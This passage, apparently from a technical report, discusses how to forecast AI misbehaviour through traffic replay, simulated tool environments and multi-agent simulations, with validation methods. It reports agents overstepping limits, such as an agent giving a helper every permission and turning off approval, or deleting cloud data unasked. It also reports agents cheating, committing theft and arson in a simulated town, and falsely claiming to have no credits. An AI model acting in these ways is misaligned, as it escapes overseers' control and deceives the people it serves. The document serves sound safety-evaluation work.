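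The audit for new misbehaviour has had one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so replay can't replace tests that look for rare and severe failures.

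### Separating the sources of error

A replay forecast can go wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, or because the conversations have changed. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's traffic and then on its own. Write R(5.4, 5.2) and R(5.4, 5.4) for the two replay rates and P for the real rate after release. Then

R(5.4, 5.2) / P = [R(5.4, 5.4) / P] × [R(5.4, 5.2) / R(5.4, 5.4)].

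The first factor on the right is the environment error. Both of its rates use the same model and the same source of conversations, so any gap beyond sampling noise must come from the simulation. The second factor is the prefix error, where only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this.

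The prefix error is more relevant here because it measures how much a model's misbehaviour depends on the traffic it receives. It combines drift, such as new topics in the news, with response, such as users trying harder tasks on a better model, and the comparison can't separate them. The largest prefix error among the 20 behaviours was a factor of 2.5, which is not small but is probably less than most people would have feared. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that replay would remain accurate after a sudden, large change in what a model can do. The prefix error also can't be calculated until the new model has been in use for a while, because the calculation requires the new traffic.

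Rates also change while the model stays the same. For the median behaviour, the variation within a deployment was larger than the change between deployments. The change between deployments was larger only for the behaviours that varied most. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during this time, so users didn't cause all of the variation. Even so, a developer should probably replay the most recent weeks of traffic. Williams and colleagues sampled from a longer period and now think recent data might have been better.

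Outside auditors have no such records, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these gave estimates that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The estimates correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to separate common failures from rare ones but a weak basis for choosing between models. Conversations with much older models still worked surprisingly well, which suggests that the rates of these behaviours in ordinary chat do not depend very strongly on the exact mix of users and topics.

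### Replaying coding agents

A chatbot can often write its next reply from the conversation alone, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and calls online services, and its next step depends on the results. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast, so OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff. They showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked it which was real. With a basic simulator, this judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when they gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to online services. Replaying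 GPT-5.4 on its own traffic also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. This is better evidence because misbehaviour rates are what the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI has since used replay before releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, calls the method "still experimental" for chat and warns of sometimes significant biases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. That is a fall of 53%, with a range of about 30% to 69% from sampling error alone. Because both models faced the same tasks and simulator, this comparison should be more reliable than either rate by itself. The judge picked the simulated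 run as real 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was less convincing than in the earlier study.

Simulated tools respond to the new model's actions, so this is no longer a pure replay. But they are most realistic when the new model does roughly what the old one did. If it acts very differently, the original run gives little evidence of how the real tools would have responded, so the simulator's output is largely a guess.

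### What happens after the first reply

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only one reply. The user never reads it, so they can't complain, follow its advice or try to push the model further. In preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

They don't explain this result, but it makes sense for chat. The prefixes already contain real exchanges from every stage of a conversation, including long ones. They don't capture how differently users react to the new model than to the old one. Even a perfect simulation of later turns could have removed only the prefix error, which for GPT-5.4 was at most about 2.5x and often smaller than the environment error. A simulated user would also have added errors.

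None of these reasons has to hold for agents that act on shared systems. In the earlier network calculation, each agent has six neighbours, and the cheating rate is 2% among agents that see only honest work and 44% among those that see a cheat. If the old model's agents cheated on 1% of tasks, about 6% of the recorded inputs contain a cheat, and replaying the new model on them gives a cheating rate of 4.5%. After the switch, the new agents see each other's work instead of the old model's. The rate rises to 12% in the next round, then to 25% and 36%, and levels off at about 42%. The replay forecast would be too low by a factor of nine even if the replay reproduced the environment perfectly, and in this example simulating more rounds would correct it.

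If the old agents cheated more than the new ones will, the forecast is too high instead, as in the earlier safeguard example.

A replay can end before the consequences of an agent's actions appear, as in one of Astra's flagged runs. A user had asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the changes. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected systems, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it. A grader can flag that decision, but the replay ends before the helper runs, and so before any colleague or other agent has to work with its changes. OpenAI also noticed in internal testing that its agents communicate with other agents working for the same user, and says its tests of contact between agents do not capture this.

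### Recorded and reactive traffic in driving simulators

Developers of self-driving cars have faced the same choice. In a *log replay*, the other cars drive exactly as they did when recorded, whatever the tested car does, while in a reactive simulation they respond to it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) describes this ability to react as one of the main reasons to simulate traffic, and finds that researchers still don't test it enough.

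In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by running four planners, the programs that decide where a car drives, through the same reconstructed street scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic. The reactive cars follow the recorded route and speed until something blocks the way, then brake. The figures are the number of runs, out of 656, that ended in each kind of collision.

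| Collision | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all the collisions in the first row under log replay were rear-end crashes. The tested car had slowed down or left its recorded path, and a recorded car, which could not brake, drove into it. Anyone who counted all collisions would have blamed the planners for crashes caused by the replay method. The result in the second row is less clear. Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that replay undercounts collisions the tested car causes, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

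OpenAI's chat replays avoid this artefact by stopping after one reply. If a tester then gave the new model the user's next recorded message, that message would be a response to something the new model never said, just as the recorded car fails to brake.

It is less clear whether replay also gets comparisons between planners wrong. Li and colleagues found the same ranking with both kinds of traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking scored too closely to separate. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a simpler, non-reactive test predicted full simulation scores about equally well whether the other cars in the simulation were recorded or reactive. But in *CaRL* (2025), the gap between two learned planners depended on the traffic. Out of 100, Diffusion Planner scored 90 with recorded traffic and 83 with reactive traffic, while the paper's planner scored 91.3 and 90.6. The paper's planner therefore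 led by about one point with recorded traffic and nearly eight with reactive traffic.

The results also depend on how the other cars react. On the harder test set in *nuPlan-R* (2025), a rule-based planner beat Diffusion Planner 75 to 69 when the surrounding cars followed a simple braking rule. When a learned model drove those cars, the rule-based planner lost 67 to 76. Making a simulation reactive can thus reverse a comparison, and the result is reliable only if the simulation models others' reactions well.

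Testers of AI agents could copy a practice from Li and colleagues, who mark each step as trusted only while the car stays close to the recorded route, because their camera images get less realistic as it moves away. In reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened in trusted steps, and they report the rest separately. In a replay of a coding agent, the tester could mark the first action that a colleague or another agent would have noticed, such as a merged change or a sent message. Misbehaviour up to that point is fairly good evidence about deployment, but anything later depends on reactions that the recording doesn't contain.

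## Building a multi-agent simulation of a deployment

In a *multi-agent simulation*, the tester builds an environment, fills it with agents that can respond to one another, and lets it run. This supplies the reactions that a recording lacks, but the tester has to decide many things that a recording already contains, such as who the other agents are and what goals they have.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town has more than 40 locations, and the agents act through more than 120 tools. They keep memories and diaries, and can change the town's rules with a 70% vote. Each agent has a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and an energy level that falls constantly. Recharging costs credits, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson.

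The researchers ran five worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four of the worlds each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's announcement of the study.

| World | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
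| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

These totals are hard to compare because the worlds lasted different lengths of time. The Grok agents were all dead after about four days, so they committed around 46 crimes a day, the same as the Gemini agents. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but did little to stay alive, and all died within a week. In the mixed world, the crime count stopped rising once seven of the ten agents had died.

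Akkil and colleagues also break down the mixed world's crimes by agent.

| Model | Crimes by each of its agents in the mixed world | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed world | Crimes per 100 actions, single-model world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 114, 102, 3 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 9, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3, 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The agents' crimes add up to 237 rather than 352, and neither source explains the difference.

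Emergence AI emphasises that Claude agents committed crimes only in the mixed world, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is thin. The two Claude agents together took 8,168 actions, and one of them, Kade, committed all three crimes, two of which were thefts. Kade was the town's risk researcher, with instructions to take risks that other agents avoid. The risk researcher in the Claude-only world committed no crimes. But if the two risk researchers were equally active and equally prone to crime, three independent crimes would all fall in the mixed world by chance one time in eight.

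The fall in Grok's rate from 4.6% to 0.4% is much larger and unlikely to be chance alone. It still doesn't show how much the other agents influenced Grok, because Grok had only three of the ten roles in the mixed world and all ten in its own. Akkil and colleagues say that crime rates follow the model rather than the role. Yet the three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so something besides the model matters a great deal. Running the mixed world several times with the models rotated among the roles would separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

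The study has other limits. The researchers ran each world several times and say the broad pattern held, but they show one representative run for each. Ten agents is a small population, and the models were inexpensive ones rather than each company's best. The agents also received live news and weather, so nobody can repeat the runs exactly, although the platform lets researchers turn these inputs off.

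The designers also made crime easy by supplying tools for punching, stealing and arson. Agents need "influence", and the instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to get it, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The intelligence specialist's role description includes the advice "Take what you can". The totals therefore show how these models behave when crime is available, labelled as crime and sometimes rewarded. Emergence AI says it does not present the results as causal claims about the models.

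### Three purposes

How realistic a simulation has to be depends on what the tester wants from it.

One run can be enough for *finding possible failures*. In Emergence World, agents lied about their credit balances to get more credits, and a developer can look for the same behaviour in a product. The tested agent, its tools and its incentives have to be close enough to the real ones that the same steps could happen in deployment. The other agents don't have to be typical, and the tester may choose unusually hostile ones. But a run without failures is weak evidence of safety. The tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

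*Comparing interventions* requires the simulation to get the differences between their outcomes right, even if the outcome levels are wrong. The simulated actors must therefore respond realistically to whatever the intervention changes. As with the driving simulators, a different model of the surrounding cars can reverse a comparison.

A simulation designed for comparisons may be useless for forecasting rates. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated a residential block in which language-model agents act as households and decide whether to move away. When households could choose any number of actions, they mostly chatted and followed their routines, and a decision to move appeared in only one of six runs. When they had to pick a single action, a decision to move appeared in all six. The researchers kept the single-action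 version because they wanted to compare influences on moving, which they couldn't do if nobody moved. That design choice partly determined how often households moved.

Forecasting rates demands the most from a simulation. The tester needs the right mix of other agents, the right frequency of each kind of task and realistic reactions, and should also check that the simulation reproduces rates from past deployments. Researchers who build these simulations rarely say they can forecast rates. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) use their simulation to generate hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market". A developer who needs a rate could get a starting figure from a replay or a pilot, and use the simulation only to estimate how much other actors' reactions would change it.

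### The decision, the outcome and the actors

The first step is to write down the decision that the simulation should inform, because this determines what to measure and what to leave out. For example, a team deciding whether staff should have to approve payments to unfamiliar suppliers can simulate the deployment with and without that requirement. A broader question such as "Is our purchasing agent safe among other agents?" is too vague to simulate.

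The outcome measure needs a denominator and a time period, as the daily crime figures for Grok and Gemini show. It should also cover more than one kind of harm. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases compared to 12 in the mixed world, 5 in Gemini's and 4 in Grok's. In most of these cases, an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down, although it did have credits.

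The simulation should record enough for the tester to check such outcomes. Akkil and colleagues had an AI classifier flag possible deception, then compared each flag with the credit ledger and other records. They could confirm only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed world. Some of the others were true reports of thefts and arson that the classifier had mistaken for fabrications.

Next the tester lists the actors whose reactions could change the outcome. Dave and colleagues, who study how AI benchmarks affect the companies that compete on them, include six AI companies, a benchmark provider, the media, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. A tester can leave out actors that react too slowly to affect the outcome within the simulated period, but can easily forget people inside the deploying company. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear reviewers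 down until they approve by reflex. A simulation in which staff read every request carefully would therefore overstate what approval achieves.

### Language-model agents or simple rules

Each actor can be a language-model agent or a program that follows fixed rules. If the actor is an AI agent in the real deployment, a language model is the obvious choice because the simulation can use the same model. Language-model agents can also respond to messages and situations that the designer did not foresee. In one comparison, they reproduced the trading patterns of real data marketplaces better than traditional approaches did (Sashihara, 2025, *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces*).

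Language models are more doubtful as substitutes for people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) had language models trade in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both propose prices. Prices converged on the competitive level less well than with human traders, and behaviour differed between model families and between buyers and sellers. A tester who uses language models to simulate human customers may be measuring the models' own trading behaviour.

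Rules are transparent and need far less computation. *AgenticMobility* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 days of traffic in a town of 16,822 people. When language models chose the route and departure time for 11,793 of them and there was no manager for road charges, one run took 2.4 million model calls and 5.7 billion tokens (the units of text that models process). When the travellers followed rules and a language model managed road charges, one run took 109 calls and under 0.9 million tokens. A hundred runs would use about 570 billion tokens in the first case and 87 million in the second. Xiao and colleagues ran each of their five versions of the simulation once.

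A sensible compromise is to use language models only for the actors whose judgment matters. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, language models make the monthly strategic decisions of AI companies, funders and the regulator, while fixed rules govern consumers, benchmark scores and market shares. The researchers also built a version in which every actor follows rules. They ran it 50 times per condition, and the version with language models 10 times.

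Running the simulation with both language-model and rule-based actors shows which conclusions depend on how the actors make decisions. Dave and colleagues simulated what happens when a benchmark provider keeps its test questions private. With language models, the gap between a company's score and its users' satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three. The rule-based version gave the same direction of change on 12 of the 13. But in a small comparison on another question, market concentration rose in one version and fell in the other. When results conflict like this, a tester needs evidence about how the real actors decide. Matching results are only partly reassuring, because both versions use the same scoring rules and would share any error in them.

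### How much the tester knows about the other agents

A tester also has to choose which models the other agents run on. This choice matters because models differ. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that, in a simulated market, some models were easier for others to manipulate, and the performance gaps between models widened as the market got more complex. How well a tester can choose depends on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations.

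An organisation that controls every agent can copy the real system into the simulation, including its models, instructions, permissions and shared files. The main remaining unknowns are the people and outside services the agents deal with. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and few possible actions, then adding more as the tester gains confidence in the safeguards. They also suggest causing faults on purpose, such as a missing agent or contradictory results from two tools, to see whether the system contains the problem or makes it worse.

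When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each knows the rules but not the others' instructions or incentives. They could agree to supply test copies of their agents for a joint simulation. Without such an agreement, a tester has to guess what the other agents are like, and should try several plausible models and goals for each.

In an open environment, agents meet counterparties that no central authority can identify, so no single mix of models is the right one to simulate. The tester can run a friendly mix, a hostile one and some in between, and report the results as a range. These runs can reveal failures and show whether a safeguard helps under every mix tried, but they can't justify forecasting a single rate.

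Proposals to test models in simulated societies have the same difficulty. Akkil and colleagues argue that safety certification should test models in representative populations of agents rather than alone. They also want to stage shocks such as phishing attacks, sudden scarcity or an agent that turns malicious, and see whether the population recovers. This would probably expose failures that single-agent tests miss. But nobody knows which population would represent an open environment, and the answer would change as companies update their agents, so a certificate would have to name the population tested. Dave and colleagues propose using simulation more modestly, to try out policies such as disclosure rules and audits and then test the resulting hypotheses on real data.

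### What agents can see and do

The tester then decides what each agent can see. Shared files matter as much as direct messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from different companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A simulation in which agents could only send messages would not have shown how the file misled them.

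The simulation must also limit what each agent sees. Dave and colleagues separate public information, such as benchmark scores, from each actor's private plans and from facts that only the simulation holds, such as a model's true capabilities. In the traffic simulation, Xiao and colleagues gave current road charges to only half the travellers. They then inspected 4,000 of the inputs and found no leaks.

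Agents should have the same tools as in deployment, connected to test accounts. For example, a purchasing agent can make a fraudulent payment with an ordinary payment tool, and the tester can identify the fraud from the simulation's records. A tool labelled as theft would make crimes easy to count, but it would also suggest the crime to the agent.

Small changes to the agents' goals can determine the result. In another of their simulations, Liu and colleagues had four participants repeatedly choose how much to pay into a shared fund. When the instructions told agents to maximise their final earnings, contributions stayed near zero, which left little room to detect anything that might reduce them further. Someone testing a fraud safeguard would have the same problem if no agent in the simulated market tried fraud.

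### Adaptation and time

Within a run, language-model agents adapt only through what they remember. In Xiao and colleagues' simulation, the traveller agents received the outcomes of their last three days and a summary of at most 500 characters, and they forgot everything else. Such limits affect how long a bad experience influences an agent, so the tester should copy the real product's memory settings.

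Organisations adapt more slowly. The road manager in the traffic simulation could change its charges only on days 20, 50 and 80. Dave and colleagues spread each company's budget changes over three months, because real companies take time to carry out a new strategy. If other vendors are likely to update their models during the simulated period, the tester can replace those models partway through. Attackers need the most freedom to adapt. The tester should tell them which attempts succeeded and let them try again, because a fixed list of attacks would show only how well the safeguard works against attackers who never learn.

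The simulation should run long enough for the slowest important reaction to happen. In the benchmark study, predictions based on the AI companies' starting capabilities got the direction of the effect of private questions wrong on three of the 13 benchmarks. The actual effects on those three appeared only after companies had shifted their research towards whatever the benchmarks rewarded.

Shorter runs may be enough to detect very large differences. In Emergence World, the worlds' crime counts diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues hope to use early data to predict how a population will develop. With only one published run per world, we can't tell how reliable such predictions would be. If the system may have a threshold like those calculated earlier, the tester should also start some runs with little misconduct and others with a lot.

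### Varying one factor

The tester now compares runs that differ only in the factor of interest. Runs started separately from the beginning may also differ in other ways. When Xiao and colleagues added the language-model manager to their language-model travellers, those travellers' trips took 6.6% less time, while car time per person in the whole town rose by 14.6%. The two runs already differed before the manager had charged anybody, so the rise may not be a side effect of the road charges.

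Xiao and colleagues suggest saving the state of the simulation just before the change and continuing from copies of it. *BazaarBench* (2026) does this with a market in which 100 agents buy and sell second-hand goods. One model runs all the agents for 30 simulated days. In a copy of the market, 20 agents then switch to the model under test while the other 80 keep the old one. All the agents keep their goods and histories, and trading continues for another week. This resembles a real release, in which a new model enters a market where traders already have habits and reputations.

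Even identical copies will diverge by chance, because language models don't always give the same answer. Comparing copies with no real change between them shows how much they diverge. In one such test, Dave and colleagues changed how a benchmark reported its scores but not what it rewarded. The gap between score and satisfaction widened in 40% to 70% of runs, depending on the benchmark, which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. When the private questions also rewarded different skills, the gap on three benchmarks widened in all ten language-model runs, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

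#### A safeguard that only looked effective

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) studies a guardrail in a simulated market. The guardrail seemed to have a strong benefit, but the result depended largely on the scaffold around the models. When the sellers' incentives were changed, profits did not move consistently in the expected direction, which makes it doubtful that the sellers were pursuing profit at all. If they weren't, the simulation could not test a guardrail against profitable misconduct.

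The researchers then replaced the sellers with scripted ones whose behaviour they knew. Guardrails increased the total benefit to buyers and sellers only when the sellers' misconduct destroyed value. Otherwise, the guardrails moved money between the two groups or reduced the total. A tester should therefore make misconduct more profitable and check that it becomes more common before testing a safeguard. A scripted version of the simulation with a known answer is a useful second check.

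The tester should also report buyers' losses separately from the combined payoff of buyers and sellers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a buyer who pays the high-quality price for a low-quality product loses $4, and the deception transfers value to the seller without creating any. A safeguard that prevented this could help buyers a lot yet barely change the combined payoff.

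### Number of runs and what to report

As with Vaid's networks, each run counts as roughly one observation of the population, no matter how many agents it contains. Runs continued from the same saved market share a history, so they are not fully independent. The tester therefore needs several separately built markets as well as repeated runs from each.

In the housing simulation, Liu and colleagues added a sentence about neighbours to every household's description and measured the change in the gap between white and Black households' departure rates. They tested 12 configurations with different models and wordings, each paired with a run that lacked the sentence. A sentence about not wanting to be in the minority widened the gap by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points across configurations. This gives a 90% interval of roughly 2.3 to 4.9 points for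 the average. A sentence about getting to know new neighbours had an effect of only 0.3 points, with a similar spread. For an effect that small, it would take about 270 configurations for the interval to exclude zero.

Picking the best of several options can take far fewer runs than deciding which of them have any effect. In the shared-fund simulation, Liu and colleagues compared five behavioural rules in 268 configurations. The rule that came first overall also came first in every random subsample of eight or more configurations. But samples of 40 matched the full results on which rules had any effect only 80% of the time.

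Liu and colleagues found that different phrasings of one rule, about disliking unequal outcomes, could move contributions in opposite directions. A hundred runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) but the same phrasing would give a precise answer about that phrasing only. The tester should therefore vary the wording and, where possible, the models along with the seed.

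A report on the simulation should show the distribution of outcomes as well as the average. If half the runs end with 3% of agents cheating and half with 80%, the average of 41.5% describes none of them. The share of runs in which cheating exceeds an acceptable limit is often more useful for making a decision than the average.

### A design for purchasing agents

Suppose a company wants to put 20 purchasing agents into an online market where other vendors' agents already trade. It has to decide whether to require staff approval for payments to unfamiliar suppliers. A simulation built mainly to compare these two policies needs fraudsters who adapt and staff who can get tired, but it doesn't have to predict the real fraud rate.

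The numbers below are starting points. If each mix has 20 markets and the rule's effect varies between them with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the 95% interval around the average effect is about ±0.9 points. If the rule reduces fraud in every mix, the company can adopt it without knowing exactly who else is in the market. If it reduces fraud in only one mix, the company has to find out which mix the real market resembles before adopting it.

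| Step | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Require staff approval for unfamiliar suppliers, or not | Names the factor and the alternative |
| Outcome | Fraudulent payments per 100 orders, money lost, and honest orders blocked or delayed | A rule that blocks everything would also stop fraud |
| Company's agents | 20 agents with the real model, instructions, memory and tools | The company controls these and can copy them |
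| Other agents | 80 agents in three mixes: mostly one model, several vendors' models, and several vendors' models with more fraudsters | The company doesn't know the real mix |
| Staff | A rule under which they miss more fraud as requests increase, based on a trial with real staff and planted frauds | Language models may not tire as people do |
| Marketplace | Fixed rules for listings, ratings and refunds | These are public and easy to program |
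| Visibility | Agents see public listings, ratings and their own messages; the company's agents also share a supplier record | One agent's mistake can mislead the others through the record |
| Tools | Real purchasing tools connected to test accounts, with none labelled as fraud | A label could suggest the crime |
| Incentives | Fraudsters keep what they steal; check that higher rewards lead to more attempts | Otherwise the rule has nothing to prevent |
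| Adaptation | Fraudsters learn which attempts worked; one vendor updates its model 30 days after the company's agents enter | The rule may work only at first |
| Time | 30 days of trading before the company's agents enter and 60 days after | Suppliers need time to build reputations, and fraudsters to adapt |
| Comparison | Three copies of each market: no approval, real approval, and requests that staff always approve | The third copy shows the effect of delay alone |
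| Runs | 20 separately built markets for each mix, with varied wording: 60 markets and 180 continuations | Each market gives one matched comparison |
| Report | The effect in every market, the worst cases, and the share of markets above the company's fraud limit, separately for each mix | An average over the mixes would assume that each is equally likely |

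## Checking whether a simulation can be trusted

The main objection to relying on a simulation is that it is just another source setting, so using one replaces one transport problem with another. A company that measures fraud among simulated suppliers and staff still has to infer what will happen among real ones. In a selection diagram, S would have an arrow into nearly every actor's behaviour, because the tester designed that behaviour instead of observing it.

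A simulation's assumptions are explicit and can be varied. A tester can rerun a simulation with staff who miss twice as many frauds, but can't change how careful the staff were in last year's pilot. If an approval rule helps in both versions of the simulation, the company doesn't need to know which one is right. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that leaving out explicit rules just moves the assumptions into the prompts and the order in which agents act, where they are harder to find.

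Testers can vary an assumption to see whether the result changes, but only if someone has noticed the assumption. Li and Tao want testers to specify who sees what, who acts when, how actions change the environment, what agents gain or lose, how everyone starts out and how each language model is configured. Even then, some assumptions are easy to miss. For instance, a tester who mentions a new rule in every agent's prompt has assumed that everyone hears of it on the first day. Other assumptions are built into the language model. How it plays a dishonest supplier depends on its training, and the tester can't look up that assumption or set it to another value. Varying an assumption also shows only whether the result depends on it, not which version is true.

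Li and Tao call simulation results "conditional implications" of the assumed mechanisms, and the tester still needs evidence that those assumptions hold. A simulation's realistic appearance is poor evidence that they do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any particular one.

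### Checking the parts, then the whole

A tester can begin by comparing each simulated actor with what is known about its real counterpart. Suppose a trial finds that staff miss 10% of planted frauds at 20 approval requests a day and 30% at 100. The simulated staff should have the same miss rates at those volumes, and should also match the real miss rate at a third volume that the tester didn't use to set them up.

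Li and Tao judge a simulation by *behaviour under constraints*, meaning whether agents' decisions respond appropriately to rules and incentives. They warn that most role-playing methods for language models reward text that stays in character. An agent can describe itself convincingly as a cautious buyer and still buy the same things after its budget is halved. Testers should therefore compare agents' decisions and ignore how plausible their conversations sound.

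Li and Tao argue, contrary to some researchers, that realistic individuals aren't enough to make a simulated group realistic, because an individual's behaviour doesn't determine what information reaches it or how rules are enforced. Experiments with AI agents support this view. In the credit experiment described earlier, changing only the order in which the agents spoke moved approval rates by more than 20 points, so even a test that uses exact copies of the deployed agents may not reproduce how they behave as a group.

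The next check is whether the simulation can predict a past group outcome. The tester sets it up using only records up to some date, freezes it, and compares its predictions with what happened afterwards. Li and Tao note that records of real group behaviour are rarely available. Where they exist, researchers compare simulated and real outcomes, such as how far information spread and how opinions changed over time. A company can use its own logs from before and after a rule change or an outage.

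Testers should also compare the prediction with a simple baseline. The earlier forecast for Vaid's networks, based on responses measured in separate team experiments, was 60% to 74% cheating, but the actual figure was 30%, an error of 30 to 44 points. Assuming that cheating would stay at its starting level of 11% would have been wrong by only 19 points. A tester who left out this baseline might have counted the forecast as a success because it correctly predicted a rise. OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 also failed, on average, to beat a simple baseline, the previous release's rates.

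A simulation can make an accurate prediction because its errors cancel out. Suppose a company's records show one fraudulent payment per 100 orders. A simulation with ten attempts per 100 orders and staff who stop nine in ten would reproduce that figure, and so would one with two attempts and staff who stop half. If the company stopped requiring staff approval, the first simulation would predict ten fraudulent payments per 100 orders and the second would predict two.

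### Changing one mechanism at a time

To detect such errors, the tester changes one mechanism and checks whether the outcome moves as expected. Li and Tao call this criterion *mechanism sensitivity*. The tester should write down the expected direction before running the simulation. For example, higher rewards should lead to more fraud attempts, as in the earlier check, and tripling the staff's workload should let more fraud through. Renaming the marketplace is a negative control because it should change nothing. If the company once changed a rule in the real marketplace, the tester can also simulate that change and compare the size of its effect with the real one.

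This check is nearly worthless when the designer programmed the response. If simulated staff are programmed to miss more frauds when they are busy, finding that approval works less well in busy weeks only restates that rule. Li and Tao accept a related criticism, that language-model agents can become "narrative wrappers" around fixed dynamics. The check is more informative about reactions that nobody programmed, such as fraudsters switching to suppliers that staff already trust.

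Li and Tao's remaining criterion is *counterfactual stability*, meaning that a comparison between two policies should hold under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend rewording agents' instructions while keeping the intent, because group behaviour can be highly sensitive to small changes in how agents are specified.

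When changing the model changes the result, the interpretation depends on whether the model represents an AI agent or a person. If the approval rule works with one vendor's purchasing agents and fails with another's, both results may be correct, and the tester should limit the conclusion to the models tested. But if the result changes when another model simulates the human staff, at least one of the models is a poor substitute for people.

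### Two environments for the same tasks

Having a second team build the simulation independently is a harder test than rewording prompts. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea did this in June 2026 for 12 office tasks involving sensitive data, such as onboarding employees and handling refunds. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the results. Each institute ran the same three models ten times on every task, with one language model, Model D, playing the user and judging the results. These tests had one agent at a time, but a multi-agent simulation needs the same kind of simulated users and judges.

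For the six tasks designed in Singapore, these are the shares of runs that met every safety criterion or every correctness criterion.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore's environment | Fully safe, Korea's environment | Fully correct, Singapore's environment | Fully correct, Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| C | 55% | 47% | 50% | 43% |

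Model B was by far the safest in both environments, so that conclusion is fairly robust. But it ranked first for correctness in Singapore's environment and last in Korea's. As a result, 58% of its runs were both fully correct and fully safe in Singapore's environment, compared with 35% in Korea's. By comparison, the two environments differed by less than five percentage points on this measure for the other five combinations of model and task set.

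A tester can attribute the variation to its sources by writing each figure as

y(model, environment) = overall average + model effect + environment effect + remainder,

and comparing the sums of squares. The remainder is large if the environments favour different models.

| Measure | Due to the model | Due to the environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 99% | less than 1% | 1% |
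| Fully correct | 16% | 33% | 51% |

With about 60 runs behind each figure, chance could produce up to about half of the variation in correctness, but only about a twentieth of the variation in safety. The institutes' environments also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. In Korea's, the agent called the simulated user as a tool, while in Singapore's the two took turns. The tool servers and the limits on run length differed too.

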